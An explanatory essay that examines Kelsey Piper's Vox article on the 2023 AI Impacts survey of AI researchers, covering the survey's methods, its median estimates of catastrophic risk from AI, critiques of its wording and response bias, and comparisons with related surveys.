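# Kelsey Piper's Vox article on the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers

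## The survey and what Piper wrote about it

In January 2024, the American news site Vox published an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper titled *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created, new study finds*. It covered a survey in which AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California, asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines might outperform people at everything, whether that would be good or bad for humanity, and how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The median answer to the last question was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Piper argued that estimates this high were not a fluke, and that the researchers were "radically unsure" whether powerful AI would turn out wonderful or catastrophic.

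Piper wrote the article for Future Perfect, a section that Vox launched in 2018. According to the introduction to her talk *Future Perfect*, the section aimed to cover the most critical issues of the day from the perspective of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. She has since left and is now a staff writer at The Argument, a Washington media company that makes the case for liberalism. Semafor's *The left gets a new publication* named her among the company's first hires.

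AI Impacts studies the future of artificial intelligence. Katja Grace co-founded it and leads its research team, according to Pillay's (2024) Time profile, *Katja Grace*. Piper took her figures from a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a peer-reviewed version in October 2025.

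### How AI Impacts ran the survey

AI Impacts gathered the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI research venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Its staff found email addresses for 20,066 of these people and wrote to all of them, but 1,607 addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question, and 95% of those reached the end of the survey. These counts come from AI Impacts' page on the survey, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

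The invitation described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would have no special reason to take part. On October 11, 2023, AI Impacts offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to one random group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so the organization extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The survey closed on October 24. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues disclosed in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that two grantmakers, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the project.

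Few respondents saw the same questionnaire. AI Impacts had more questions than one person would be willing to answer, so it sent most of them to random subsets of respondents. Each respondent judged only four of 39 concrete tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch. Some estimated when machines would surpass people at every task, and others when machines could take over every occupation. For the timing questions, half the respondents received a fixed set of future years and gave a probability for each, while the other half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the years.

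One question has 655 answers and another has 2,704 because fewer people were shown the first. This has caused some confusion, since a reader may assume that most people skipped it. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) reports that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and that the figure never fell below 90%. Because questions were assigned at random, each smaller group is a fair sample of everyone who took the survey, though a noisier one.

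Nearly all respondents received some form of question about catastrophe. They were first asked to assume that machines would eventually surpass people at every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each later received one of three differently worded questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

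Grace had run almost the same survey twice before. The 2016 and 2022 editions went only to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In 2022, 738 people replied, or 17% of those contacted. The 2023 edition added four venues and some new questions, and drew nearly four times as many replies. Most of the wording stayed the same, so the years can be compared. The researchers also checked whether adding venues had changed the answers, and found that the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample.

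### Two definitions of human-level AI

The survey's main term is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Under this demanding standard, a machine that writes software better than any engineer but cannot rewire a house would not qualify, nor would one that can do everything but at ten times the cost of a person. Respondents also had to leave aside tasks where being human is the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI would exist once the machines were possible, even if nobody bought them.

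Full automation of labor, or FAOL, applies the same standard to jobs. It arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do every job better and more cheaply than people. The jury exception and the instruction about feasibility apply too.

Respondents put the two milestones decades apart, even though an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The questions were also set up differently. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before the FAOL question, respondents considered the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

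The question about the five outcomes was only about HLMI, and researchers had to assume it would exist when they answered. A researcher could therefore have given a high chance of disaster, or zero, whether they expected such machines within a few years or centuries later.

### What a median of 5% means

AI Impacts reported most of its risk results as medians. A median is the middle answer when all the answers are lined up from lowest to highest. If five researchers put the chance that AI ends in extinction at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5%, and one of the five thinks extinction is more likely than not. If all five say 5%, the median is still 5%, but none of them thinks so.

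A median of 5% means that at least half the group answered 5% or more, and at least half answered 5% or less. We can't work out from this how many researchers expect extinction. The share could be zero, or as high as just under half if everyone above the middle expected it. The mean, or ordinary average, is more affected by extreme answers. In the first example it is 17.2%, because the single answer of 60% pulls it up.

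A median also doesn't represent a typical researcher's opinion. In the question about five outcomes, every respondent's percentages had to add up to 100, but the five medians AI Impacts published (10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%) add up to 75. Each median comes from a separate ranking of the answers, with different people in the middle.

News coverage tended to obscure how much the researchers' individual guesses varied. The Washington Examiner's headline, *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), presented them as a joint claim by the profession, although the story itself correctly referred to a majority of respondents.

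### Piper's argument

Piper began with the 2016 survey and how odd its result looked at the time. The median respondent had put a 5% chance on AI, the technology the respondents were building, leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Hardly anyone was discussing catastrophe from AI in public then, and the finding was immediately controversial.

She then reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome, and that 57.8% gave at least 5% to the "extremely bad" outcome. She gave the hopes as much weight as the fears, quoting the researchers' remark that many people with high probabilities of bad outcomes also have high probabilities of good ones. She slightly overstated the findings when she wrote that most respondents considered both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes "probable". Grace and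 colleagues found that 64% gave both a probability above zero, which is a much weaker claim.

Piper took the doubts about the 2016 survey seriously. The people who ran it were worried about extinction from AI and might have tilted the results. Respondents might have typed in a number without thinking hard. Only about a fifth of the researchers contacted replied, and those who felt most relaxed about AI might not have bothered. In the survey's defense, she noted that the team had written to every author at two leading conferences and had asked about far more than extinction. Apart from the extinction answers, she was most struck by how much the experts disagreed with one another, which she called hardly unusual in the sciences.

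When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, the median for an "extremely bad" outcome was again 5%. Piper pointed out that respondents disagreed fiercely, with 48% putting the chance at 10% or higher and a quarter putting it at zero. In response to criticism, the team had also added more explicit questions about extinction and disempowerment, which produced medians of 5% and 10%. The 2023 results were in the same range. AI Impacts had varied its wordings in both earlier surveys, although Piper presented this as a feature of the 2023 edition. Its addition to the extinction questions in 2023 was a version with a 100-year limit.

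Her main inference from this was that the first survey's result is hard to believe was a fluke, because all three surveys agree so closely. The argument is sound if "fluke" means an accident of who happened to answer in 2016, and the size of the 2023 sample strengthens it. It does less to rule out a flaw that all three surveys share, because asking nearly the same questions of people recruited in nearly the same way would reproduce that flaw each time.

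Piper's second argument was that respondents had probably encountered the question before. Critics in 2016 could fairly say that most machine learning researchers had never seriously considered existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. By 2023 the subject was widely discussed. ChatGPT had come out, and two well-publicized open letters had warned of the dangers of AI. Piper found it hard to imagine that many respondents were meeting the question for the first time. That seems right, but people can encounter a question without thinking about it much. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues report that only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Most of the answers therefore come from people who know the technology well but have given this question only moderate thought.

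Her conclusion was modest, given the numbers. She wrote that machine learning researchers, like the rest of us, do not know whether to expect something amazing or something catastrophic. She did not tell readers that AI would probably kill them, or that the experts thought so. She added that people naturally look to experts when a technology does not yet exist, but that even the most respected experts disagree about this one.

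The researchers also disagree about what to do. Of the 675 respondents asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 34.7% chose slower progress, 38.4% chose faster progress, and 26.9% chose the current speed. They agreed more about safety research, which 70% wanted society to prioritize more than it did. Yet Piper noticed that many of "the same respondents" did not regard work on AI alignment as unusually valuable. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. The survey used a description by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compared the danger to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Only 31% of respondents considered the problem more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

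"The same respondents" may not be literally true. The safety question received 1,329 answers and the question about the value of alignment work received 1,321. These add up to 2,650, the number of people who finished the survey, which suggests that each question went to a separate random half. Piper's point still holds. If 70% of researchers want more safety research and 69% rate alignment no higher than other problems, at least 39% must hold both views. The two views are also compatible, because the survey's definition of safety research included policy work and methods for making AI systems easier to interpret. A respondent could want more of it without ranking alignment above the rest of the field.

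Piper's article gives no forecast dates for human-level AI. Grace and colleagues included the dates in the first paragraph of their abstract, and the date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

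## What the answers on extinction show

AI Impacts measured the risk of catastrophe in four ways in 2023, through the question about five long-run outcomes and the three more direct ones. Grace and colleagues report these results:

| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI turning out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
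| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The last column counts people who answered 10% or higher. Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" in one passage, as does Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a separate survey of AI experts. That wording can't be right for the question about control, because if 51% of people had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%.

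The last column shows that 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance on the question about control, against 47% on the general question. That difference is small, but the median for the control question is twice that of the others. The answers near the middle were round numbers, 5% on one side and 10% on the other, so a shift of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

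On the question that everyone received, 58% of respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About 42% therefore put the chance below 5%, and about 20% put it from 5% to just under 10%.

Half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, but news reports tended to drop the words "or more". Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority thought there was a 5% chance of an existential threat, though at most a fifth of respondents can have answered exactly 5%. It also reported that nearly 58% agreed AI "could trigger catastrophic consequences", but a researcher who answers 2% also thinks it could. At least 64% of respondents meet that looser test, because that many gave some chance to both the best and the worst outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*,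 though hostile to the survey, reported the 5% result correctly.

### A warning, a reassurance or a shrug

Many people read these figures as a warning. Half or more of the researchers who answered, all of them published at leading venues, see at least a 5% chance that their field's work ends in extinction or something comparably permanent. Such a danger deserves attention even if it isn't the most likely outcome, because nobody could undo it. Grace argues that the answers matter even if they are poor forecasts. People had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried, and the survey shows that this was false.

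Grace also argues for treating 5% as a floor. AI Impacts randomly assigned one group of respondents to judge only the risk from losing control of AI, and another to judge only the risk within the next 100 years. Each of these is part of the total risk from AI over all time, so neither can be larger than the total. Both groups had medians of at least 5%, so Grace infers that the median estimate of the total risk must be at least 5% too. This follows if people's answers are consistent in this way, but the higher median for the narrower question about control suggests that they aren't always.

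The same data can also be read as reassuring. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. The median probability was 10% for an "extremely good" outcome and 5% for an "extremely bad" one. AI Impacts also asked 671 people how far concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 44% answered "to a large extent", 11% "almost entirely", and only 17% "not much" or "hardly at all".

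Two further results support this view. Respondents judged how likely at least some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median below an even chance, and a prominent argument for extinction-level danger depends on it. Separately, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly ranked seventh by extreme concern. That ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scenario can deserve concern for being likely or for being terrible, and we can't tell from the answers which respondents had in mind.

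Piper took neither side. She thought the most reasonable reading was that researchers don't know, and the best evidence for this is the overlap between the first two readings. Of the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Those 48% make up about a third of all respondents, and more than half of the 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance.

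Both statistics are also crude. The 68% groups someone who puts good outcomes at 41% and bad ones at 39% with someone who is almost certain of a good outcome. The 58% groups someone who answered 5% with someone who answered 90%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the survey "full of contradictions", but optimism is consistent with a 5% chance of disaster. A researcher can put a good future at 70%, a mediocre one at 25% and extinction at 5%.

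### Doubt within one person and disagreement between people

"Radically unsure" can describe a group whose members are all in doubt, or one whose members are certain but disagree. If ten researchers each put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, their average is the same as if five said 0% and five said 100%, but in the second case nobody is in doubt and half of them are completely wrong. More evidence might help the first group make up their minds, while an outsider would first want to know why the members of the second group disagree.

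The survey found some of each. The 64% who gave a chance to both extremes are evidence of doubt within individuals, but only weak evidence, since 1% on each would count. The figure for net optimists is stronger evidence, as is the one for net pessimists, 59% of whom gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

Disagreement between respondents was at least as large. In 2023, 42% of them put the chance of the worst outcome below 5%, while 38% put it at 10% or more. Grace and colleagues plotted the answers of 800 randomly chosen respondents side by side, and the answers ranged from extremely optimistic to extremely pessimistic. Answers to the questions about AI in 2043 varied similarly. No more than 55% of respondents answered "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

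Piper's contrast between something amazing and something catastrophic fits the profession as a whole better than it fits the typical researcher. It sounds like even odds, but few respondents can have given answers like that. Half gave 10% or less to the extremely good outcome, and half gave 5% or less to the extremely bad one. This suggests that many of them put most of their weight on the three outcomes in between, which Piper's contrast leaves out. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance thinks it unlikely, even if that chance is high enough to worry everyone else.

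The probabilities in the AI Impacts survey don't show why one expert says 1% and another says 30%. Field designed the 2025 survey to address that gap by measuring how convincing experts found various "threat models", or accounts of how AI might lead to disaster. This is more useful for resolving the disagreement. If two researchers differ because one doubts a particular route to catastrophe, they can look for evidence about that route.

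For example, in Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, expert forecasters put the risk of a deadly global catastrophe from AI about five times higher in a world of rapid AI progress than in a world of slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because rapid progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill 10% of the world's population, the threshold in the question. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one that large could happen. On this point at least, they disagreed about how governments would react.

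### Whether the answers held steady

Piper based much of her argument on the agreement between the three surveys. The median probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

The drop of ten percentage points is too large to be sampling noise. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, it is more than four times the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. Researchers did not simply become more optimistic either, since Grace and colleagues report that the average probability of extreme outcomes fell at both ends, good and bad. They call the change slight, which understates a fall of about a third in the mean over fourteen months. Between the same two surveys, the dates respondents expected for HLMI also moved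 much earlier.

The median stayed at 5% because, when people answer in round numbers, opinion can shift a long way without changing it. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If another 3% had done so, the median would have risen above 5%, probably to 10%. In 2023, 42% gave less than 5%, so the median would have fallen only if that group had grown by about eight more percentage points.

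Piper's inference that the 2016 result was no fluke still holds, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that researchers' level of concern stayed constant.

The median chance that respondents gave to an extremely good outcome also changed, falling from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and staying there in 2023. The typical answer about disaster was the same in 2023 as in 2016, and Piper's argument about stability concerned only that answer.

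In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022. Respondents again divided their probability among five outcomes. According to Grace and colleagues, the median for "extremely bad" was 2%, less than half the figure in any of the three AI Impacts surveys. This suggests that the 5% figure is less certain than the agreement among those three surveys makes it look, though it doesn't mean that 5% was a fluke.

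Karger and colleagues, whom Grace and colleagues also cite, asked several groups in 2022 how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. One would expect lower answers than in the AI Impacts survey, because the question was narrower: it had a deadline and left out disempowerment. The study also had only 59 experts across AI, nuclear and biological risk, and the plausible range for the AI experts' median ran from about 0.5% to 10%. The AI experts' result is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, but the superforecasters' result is much harder to reconcile with them. It suggests that skill at forecasting and knowledge of AI may shift estimates in different directions.

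### What researchers wanted done

Piper wrote that experts seemed to disagree even more about what to do than about whether there was a problem. The answers on speed partly support this, since no option came close to a majority. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 5% of respondents chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster".

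Even so, Piper overstates the spread when she says these answers "varied enormously". About four in five respondents chose the current speed or one step either side of it. The clearest imbalance was at the extremes, where three times as many people wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower. Respondents were also told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Anyone who did so could not have rejected a slowdown for fear that a rival company or country would pull ahead, which is one of the most common objections in practice.

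Respondents who preferred faster progress weren't necessarily indifferent to risk, either. They were choosing the pace that made them most hopeful overall, and faster progress might bring medical treatments or prosperity sooner, as well as danger. Someone could agree with the forecasters who think rapid progress raises the risk of catastrophe and still think the benefits are worth it.

Piper's comparison fails on safety research, because 70% of respondents agreed that it deserved a higher priority. That was up from 49% in 2016, but the figure had already reached 68% by the summer of 2022. Nearly all of the rise therefore came before ChatGPT's release that November and wasn't caused by the publicity about AI that followed.

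Respondents were more divided over Russell's version of the alignment problem. It was "very important" to 41% of them and "among the most important problems in the field" to another 13%. A majority also considered it harder than other problems in AI, with 36% choosing "harder" and 21% "much harder". Yet most did not think it more valuable to work on today, which Piper found striking. Difficulty may be part of the explanation, since a researcher can think a problem is very important and still doubt that anyone can make much progress on it yet. All three ratings had risen since 2016, so researchers were taking the problem more seriously even though they had not put it first.

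Support among AI researchers for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023, but the surveys don't measure that change directly. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% preferred slower progress. But that survey offered no option to stop, asked about AI progress as a whole, and asked what would make people optimistic rather than what they would support. The increase could come from differences in the questions or in who answered them, as well as from a change of mind. Sandle presents the result as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, though the 2023 survey suggests it had already done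 so at least three years earlier.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They reasoned that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, a problem the 2023 question told respondents to set aside. Because the signatories chose to sign, their number doesn't measure what share of AI researchers agrees with them. They asked for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for an immediate one, so even a researcher who was content with the current speed could support the statement.

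## Whether the wording or the choice of respondents produced the result

Soon after AI Impacts published the 2023 results, several AI researchers argued that the alarming figures came from how the questions were worded or from who chose to answer them. Their objections are also relevant to Piper's article, because she relied on AI Impacts for her figures.

### Questions that assume powerful AI

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which not every AI researcher takes for granted. Dietterich thought people could use almost any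 answer to such a question to support an alarming conclusion.

Of the four questions about catastrophe, only the one with five outcomes asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist. The other three referred to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", so a researcher who thought HLMI impossible could give a low answer for that reason. If the assumption had inflated the results, one would expect the highest answers where it appeared, but the mean there was only 9%. AI Impacts reported means of 16.2% for the general question about extinction or disempowerment and 19.4% for the one about losing control.

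The comparison is imperfect because people who must divide 100% among five outcomes may give less to the extremes than people who write down a single number. Respondents also saw the HLMI question first, so they may already have been thinking about very powerful machines when they answered the others. Still, there is no sign in the results that the assumption raised the answers.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, when, or what the AI could do. He also thought such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems.

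The question about control includes a rough mechanism, and it produced the highest median of the four, so vagueness probably doesn't explain the high figures. People often find a specific story more believable than the general claim that contains it, so a detailed scenario might have raised the estimates further. As for distraction, Grace replied that surveys shouldn't ask only about existential risk, but that at least one should ask about it. Half the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction.

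Dietterich's other complaint, that most respondents probably hadn't analyzed the risk carefully, is harder to answer. Nobody asked them to justify their numbers, and Grace and colleagues estimated that the median respondent spent 16 minutes on the whole survey. Grace doesn't really dispute this. She calls the answers rough estimates and would rather see people respond with more dedicated analysis than act on the exact numbers. This is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger, but it is a weaker objection to Piper, whose conclusion was about what researchers believe.

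### What respondents counted as extremely bad

None of the four questions was about extinction alone. A future in which people survive but machines make every important decision forever would count as "permanent and severe disempowerment". A lasting worldwide dictatorship might count as "extremely bad".

In her October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace lists the question's broad wording among the survey's most serious limitations. Her team chose it to include futures that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people were still alive. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Grace suspects the fraction may be low, because some respondents mentioned other dangers in their comments and AI researchers she has come across often seem more worried about those. She warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

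Piper quoted both wordings correctly, but she also described the 2016 result as a 5% chance of "ending human life on Earth forever", which goes further than the question's wording. If each respondent's answers were consistent, the median for literal extinction could not be higher than the published figure and could be much lower.

In the journal version of the survey, Grace and colleagues offer a partial defense: the medians for "extremely bad" outcomes and for extinction or disempowerment were close, which might mean that most respondents had the same catastrophes in mind for both. But the means were much further apart. Even if the two categories did match, the answers wouldn't show which respondents were thinking of extinction and which were thinking of disempowerment.

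For many decisions, the difference between extinction and a permanent loss of control over the future hardly matters, since both would be disasters. It matters more when people try to work out what could cause the outcome. A reader who sees "extinction" may think of an engineered virus, while a respondent may have been thinking of people gradually handing over power.

### Whether people who write 5% mean 5%

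Karger and colleagues found that wording can greatly change estimates like these. They asked college graduates about the existential risk from AI in two ways. In one version, they first gave the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Estimates from that version were almost a million times lower, a change that would turn 5% into roughly one in 20 million.

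Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers might show a similar effect, though they expect people with quantitative training to be less susceptible. Grace also gives reasons to doubt that it explains the 5%. A respondent who believed the chance was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%. Many people answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they had also been trying to express a tiny number. She knows of only one study that has found the effect, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are better. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment.

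Joshua Blake raised a milder version of the worry in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He guessed that many people put 5% to mean "small chance, don't know", so he treated the published median as an upper bound, whereas Grace treats it as a lower bound. If Blake is right and everyone who answered from 5% to just under 10% really meant 1%, then about 62% of respondents to the question with five outcomes would be below 5%, and so would the median. The share who answered 10% or more would still be 38%, which makes it a safer figure to quote than the median.

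In the same study by Karger and colleagues, the choice of respondents also made a large difference. The AI experts' median answer was about eight times the superforecasters', and wording can't explain the gap because both groups received the same question.

### The people who replied

AI Impacts got responses from 15% of the researchers it contacted, and those unworried by AI might never have opened the survey. When Grace presented the findings on the Effective Altruism Forum (*Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, 2024), a commenter named lilly said the response rate was too low to reveal much about what researchers in general think, and noted that leading medical journals ask for rates above 60% or 65%.

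Grace answers that the rate is normal for a survey of this kind. In an analysis of 199 surveys that she cites, the median response rate was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect only about 10%. Higher payments may not help much. When her team offered $100 in 2022, fewer people replied, if anything. AI Impacts therefore did about as well as anyone could expect, but its results could still be biased if the people who replied think differently from those who did not.

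Strong self-selection can greatly change a survey's result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered a version of the extinction question. Their median answer before the event was in the range from 40% to 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but much of the gap probably arose because these people had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject.

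AI Impacts told recipients much less about its survey, describing the topic as "the future of AI progress". The invitation wasn't completely neutral, because it included some of the researchers' names and affiliations and links to the earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have found out more. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its warnings about AI. The response rates were similar, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

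Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many of them probably left before reaching that page. On the extreme assumption that all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share of people who gave at least 5% from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%.

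In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), another survey of machine learning researchers, had 4,102 responses, of which only 2,385 (58%) were complete. Grace worked out a worst case in which the least worried 5% of respondents quit and another 5% skipped the later extinction question. The medians would still have been 5%. This rules out the idea that the 2023 result came from less worried respondents quitting in disgust, but it doesn't address people who never started the survey.

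Piper's best evidence on campaigners comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey to make a point about it, yet this group's median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Campaigners therefore can't be responsible for the headline result.

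A drawback of this defense is that it relies on the respondents who had thought least about the question. In the forum discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered respondents' lack of thought a much larger complication than the response rate, though he believed that researchers who had studied the issue in detail tended to be somewhat more worried.

Grace's check also doesn't cover people who don't respond because they dislike the whole subject, such as Dietterich. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though Grace thinks that unlikely and expects the number to be small. Even at 10%, if all of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5% and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least a 5% chance would fall from 58% to about 53%, and the median would not change.

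### Missing groups and interested funders

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation, as she generally does when strangers email asking her to do more work. She suspected that busy senior people were less likely to answer than junior ones.

Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, but their views were similar to those of other respondents. Of these highly cited researchers, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field, the figure was 48%. Women replied less often and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers from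 Asia also replied less often, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, twice the North American and European figure. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate of risk.

Omitting ethics conferences limits whom the survey represents, though it doesn't distort the answers of the people AI Impacts set out to study. Researchers who specialize in the harms AI does to people today might have ranked the dangers differently, and readers can't tell from a headline about "AI experts" that the survey included few such researchers.

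Critics also pointed to the survey's funding. Several backers of AI Impacts are connected with effective altruism, and some have supported campaigns about existential risk from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies those campaigns, said some people in AI were uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk because they felt it came at the expense of other issues.

Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. In her *FAQ* she adds that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because funders may give readily when they already share her sense of which questions are important. This could affect what the survey covers even if no one tampered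 with the answers. Her team did register its analysis plan in advance and publish the questions and anonymized data, so critics can check for tampering themselves. The funding better explains why the survey asks about extinction at all than why the median was 5%.

### How much bias it would take

In the forum discussion, Christiano asked how large the bias would have to be. Roughly 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and he supposed that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest.

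A survey might invite 1,000 researchers, 182 of whom are worried. If 33% of the worried researchers and 11% of the others reply, the survey receives about 60 answers from the worried group and 90 from the rest. The response rate is then 15%, and worried researchers make up 40% of respondents but only 18% of those invited. In general, if worried researchers make up a share *q* of respondents and reply at *r* times the rate of the others, their share of those invited is *q* / (*q* + *r*(1 − *q*)).

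The same formula can be applied to the question about five outcomes:

| How much likelier worried people were to reply | True share giving 5% or more | True share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 times | 48% | 29% |
| 2 times | 41% | 23% |
| 3 times | 31% | 17% |

"Worried" means giving at least the probability at the top of the column. A ratio of about 1.4 would reduce the 58% to 50%, and a larger one would put the median below 5%.

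Christiano thought a ratio of two or three implausible because the invitation revealed so little. The largest differences between demographic groups were around 1.5, and he guessed that a bias linked to opinions would be no bigger and could go either way. An observed 40% might then reflect a true figure anywhere from 30% to 50%. His guess is reasonable, but some ratios in his range would lower the median, so the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of disaster is fragile. Even a threefold bias, though, would leave nearly a third of researchers giving at least 5%, which is still a substantial minority.

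### Whether the result was a fluke

Piper argued that the similar results in 2022 and 2023 made it hard to believe the 2016 result was a fluke. Repeating a survey rules out chance, and it can rule out causes that changed between rounds. Only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023, but the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was the same, so dropouts can't have produced the result. AI Impacts was almost unknown in 2016 and much better known by 2023, so it is unlikely that people who recognized the organization produced the result.

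Repeating the survey can't reveal a bias common to every round, though. AI Impacts describes almost all of the 2023 questions as identical to those in the earlier surveys, and Grace led all three. A larger sample wouldn't reveal such a bias either, since it only makes a biased estimate more precise.

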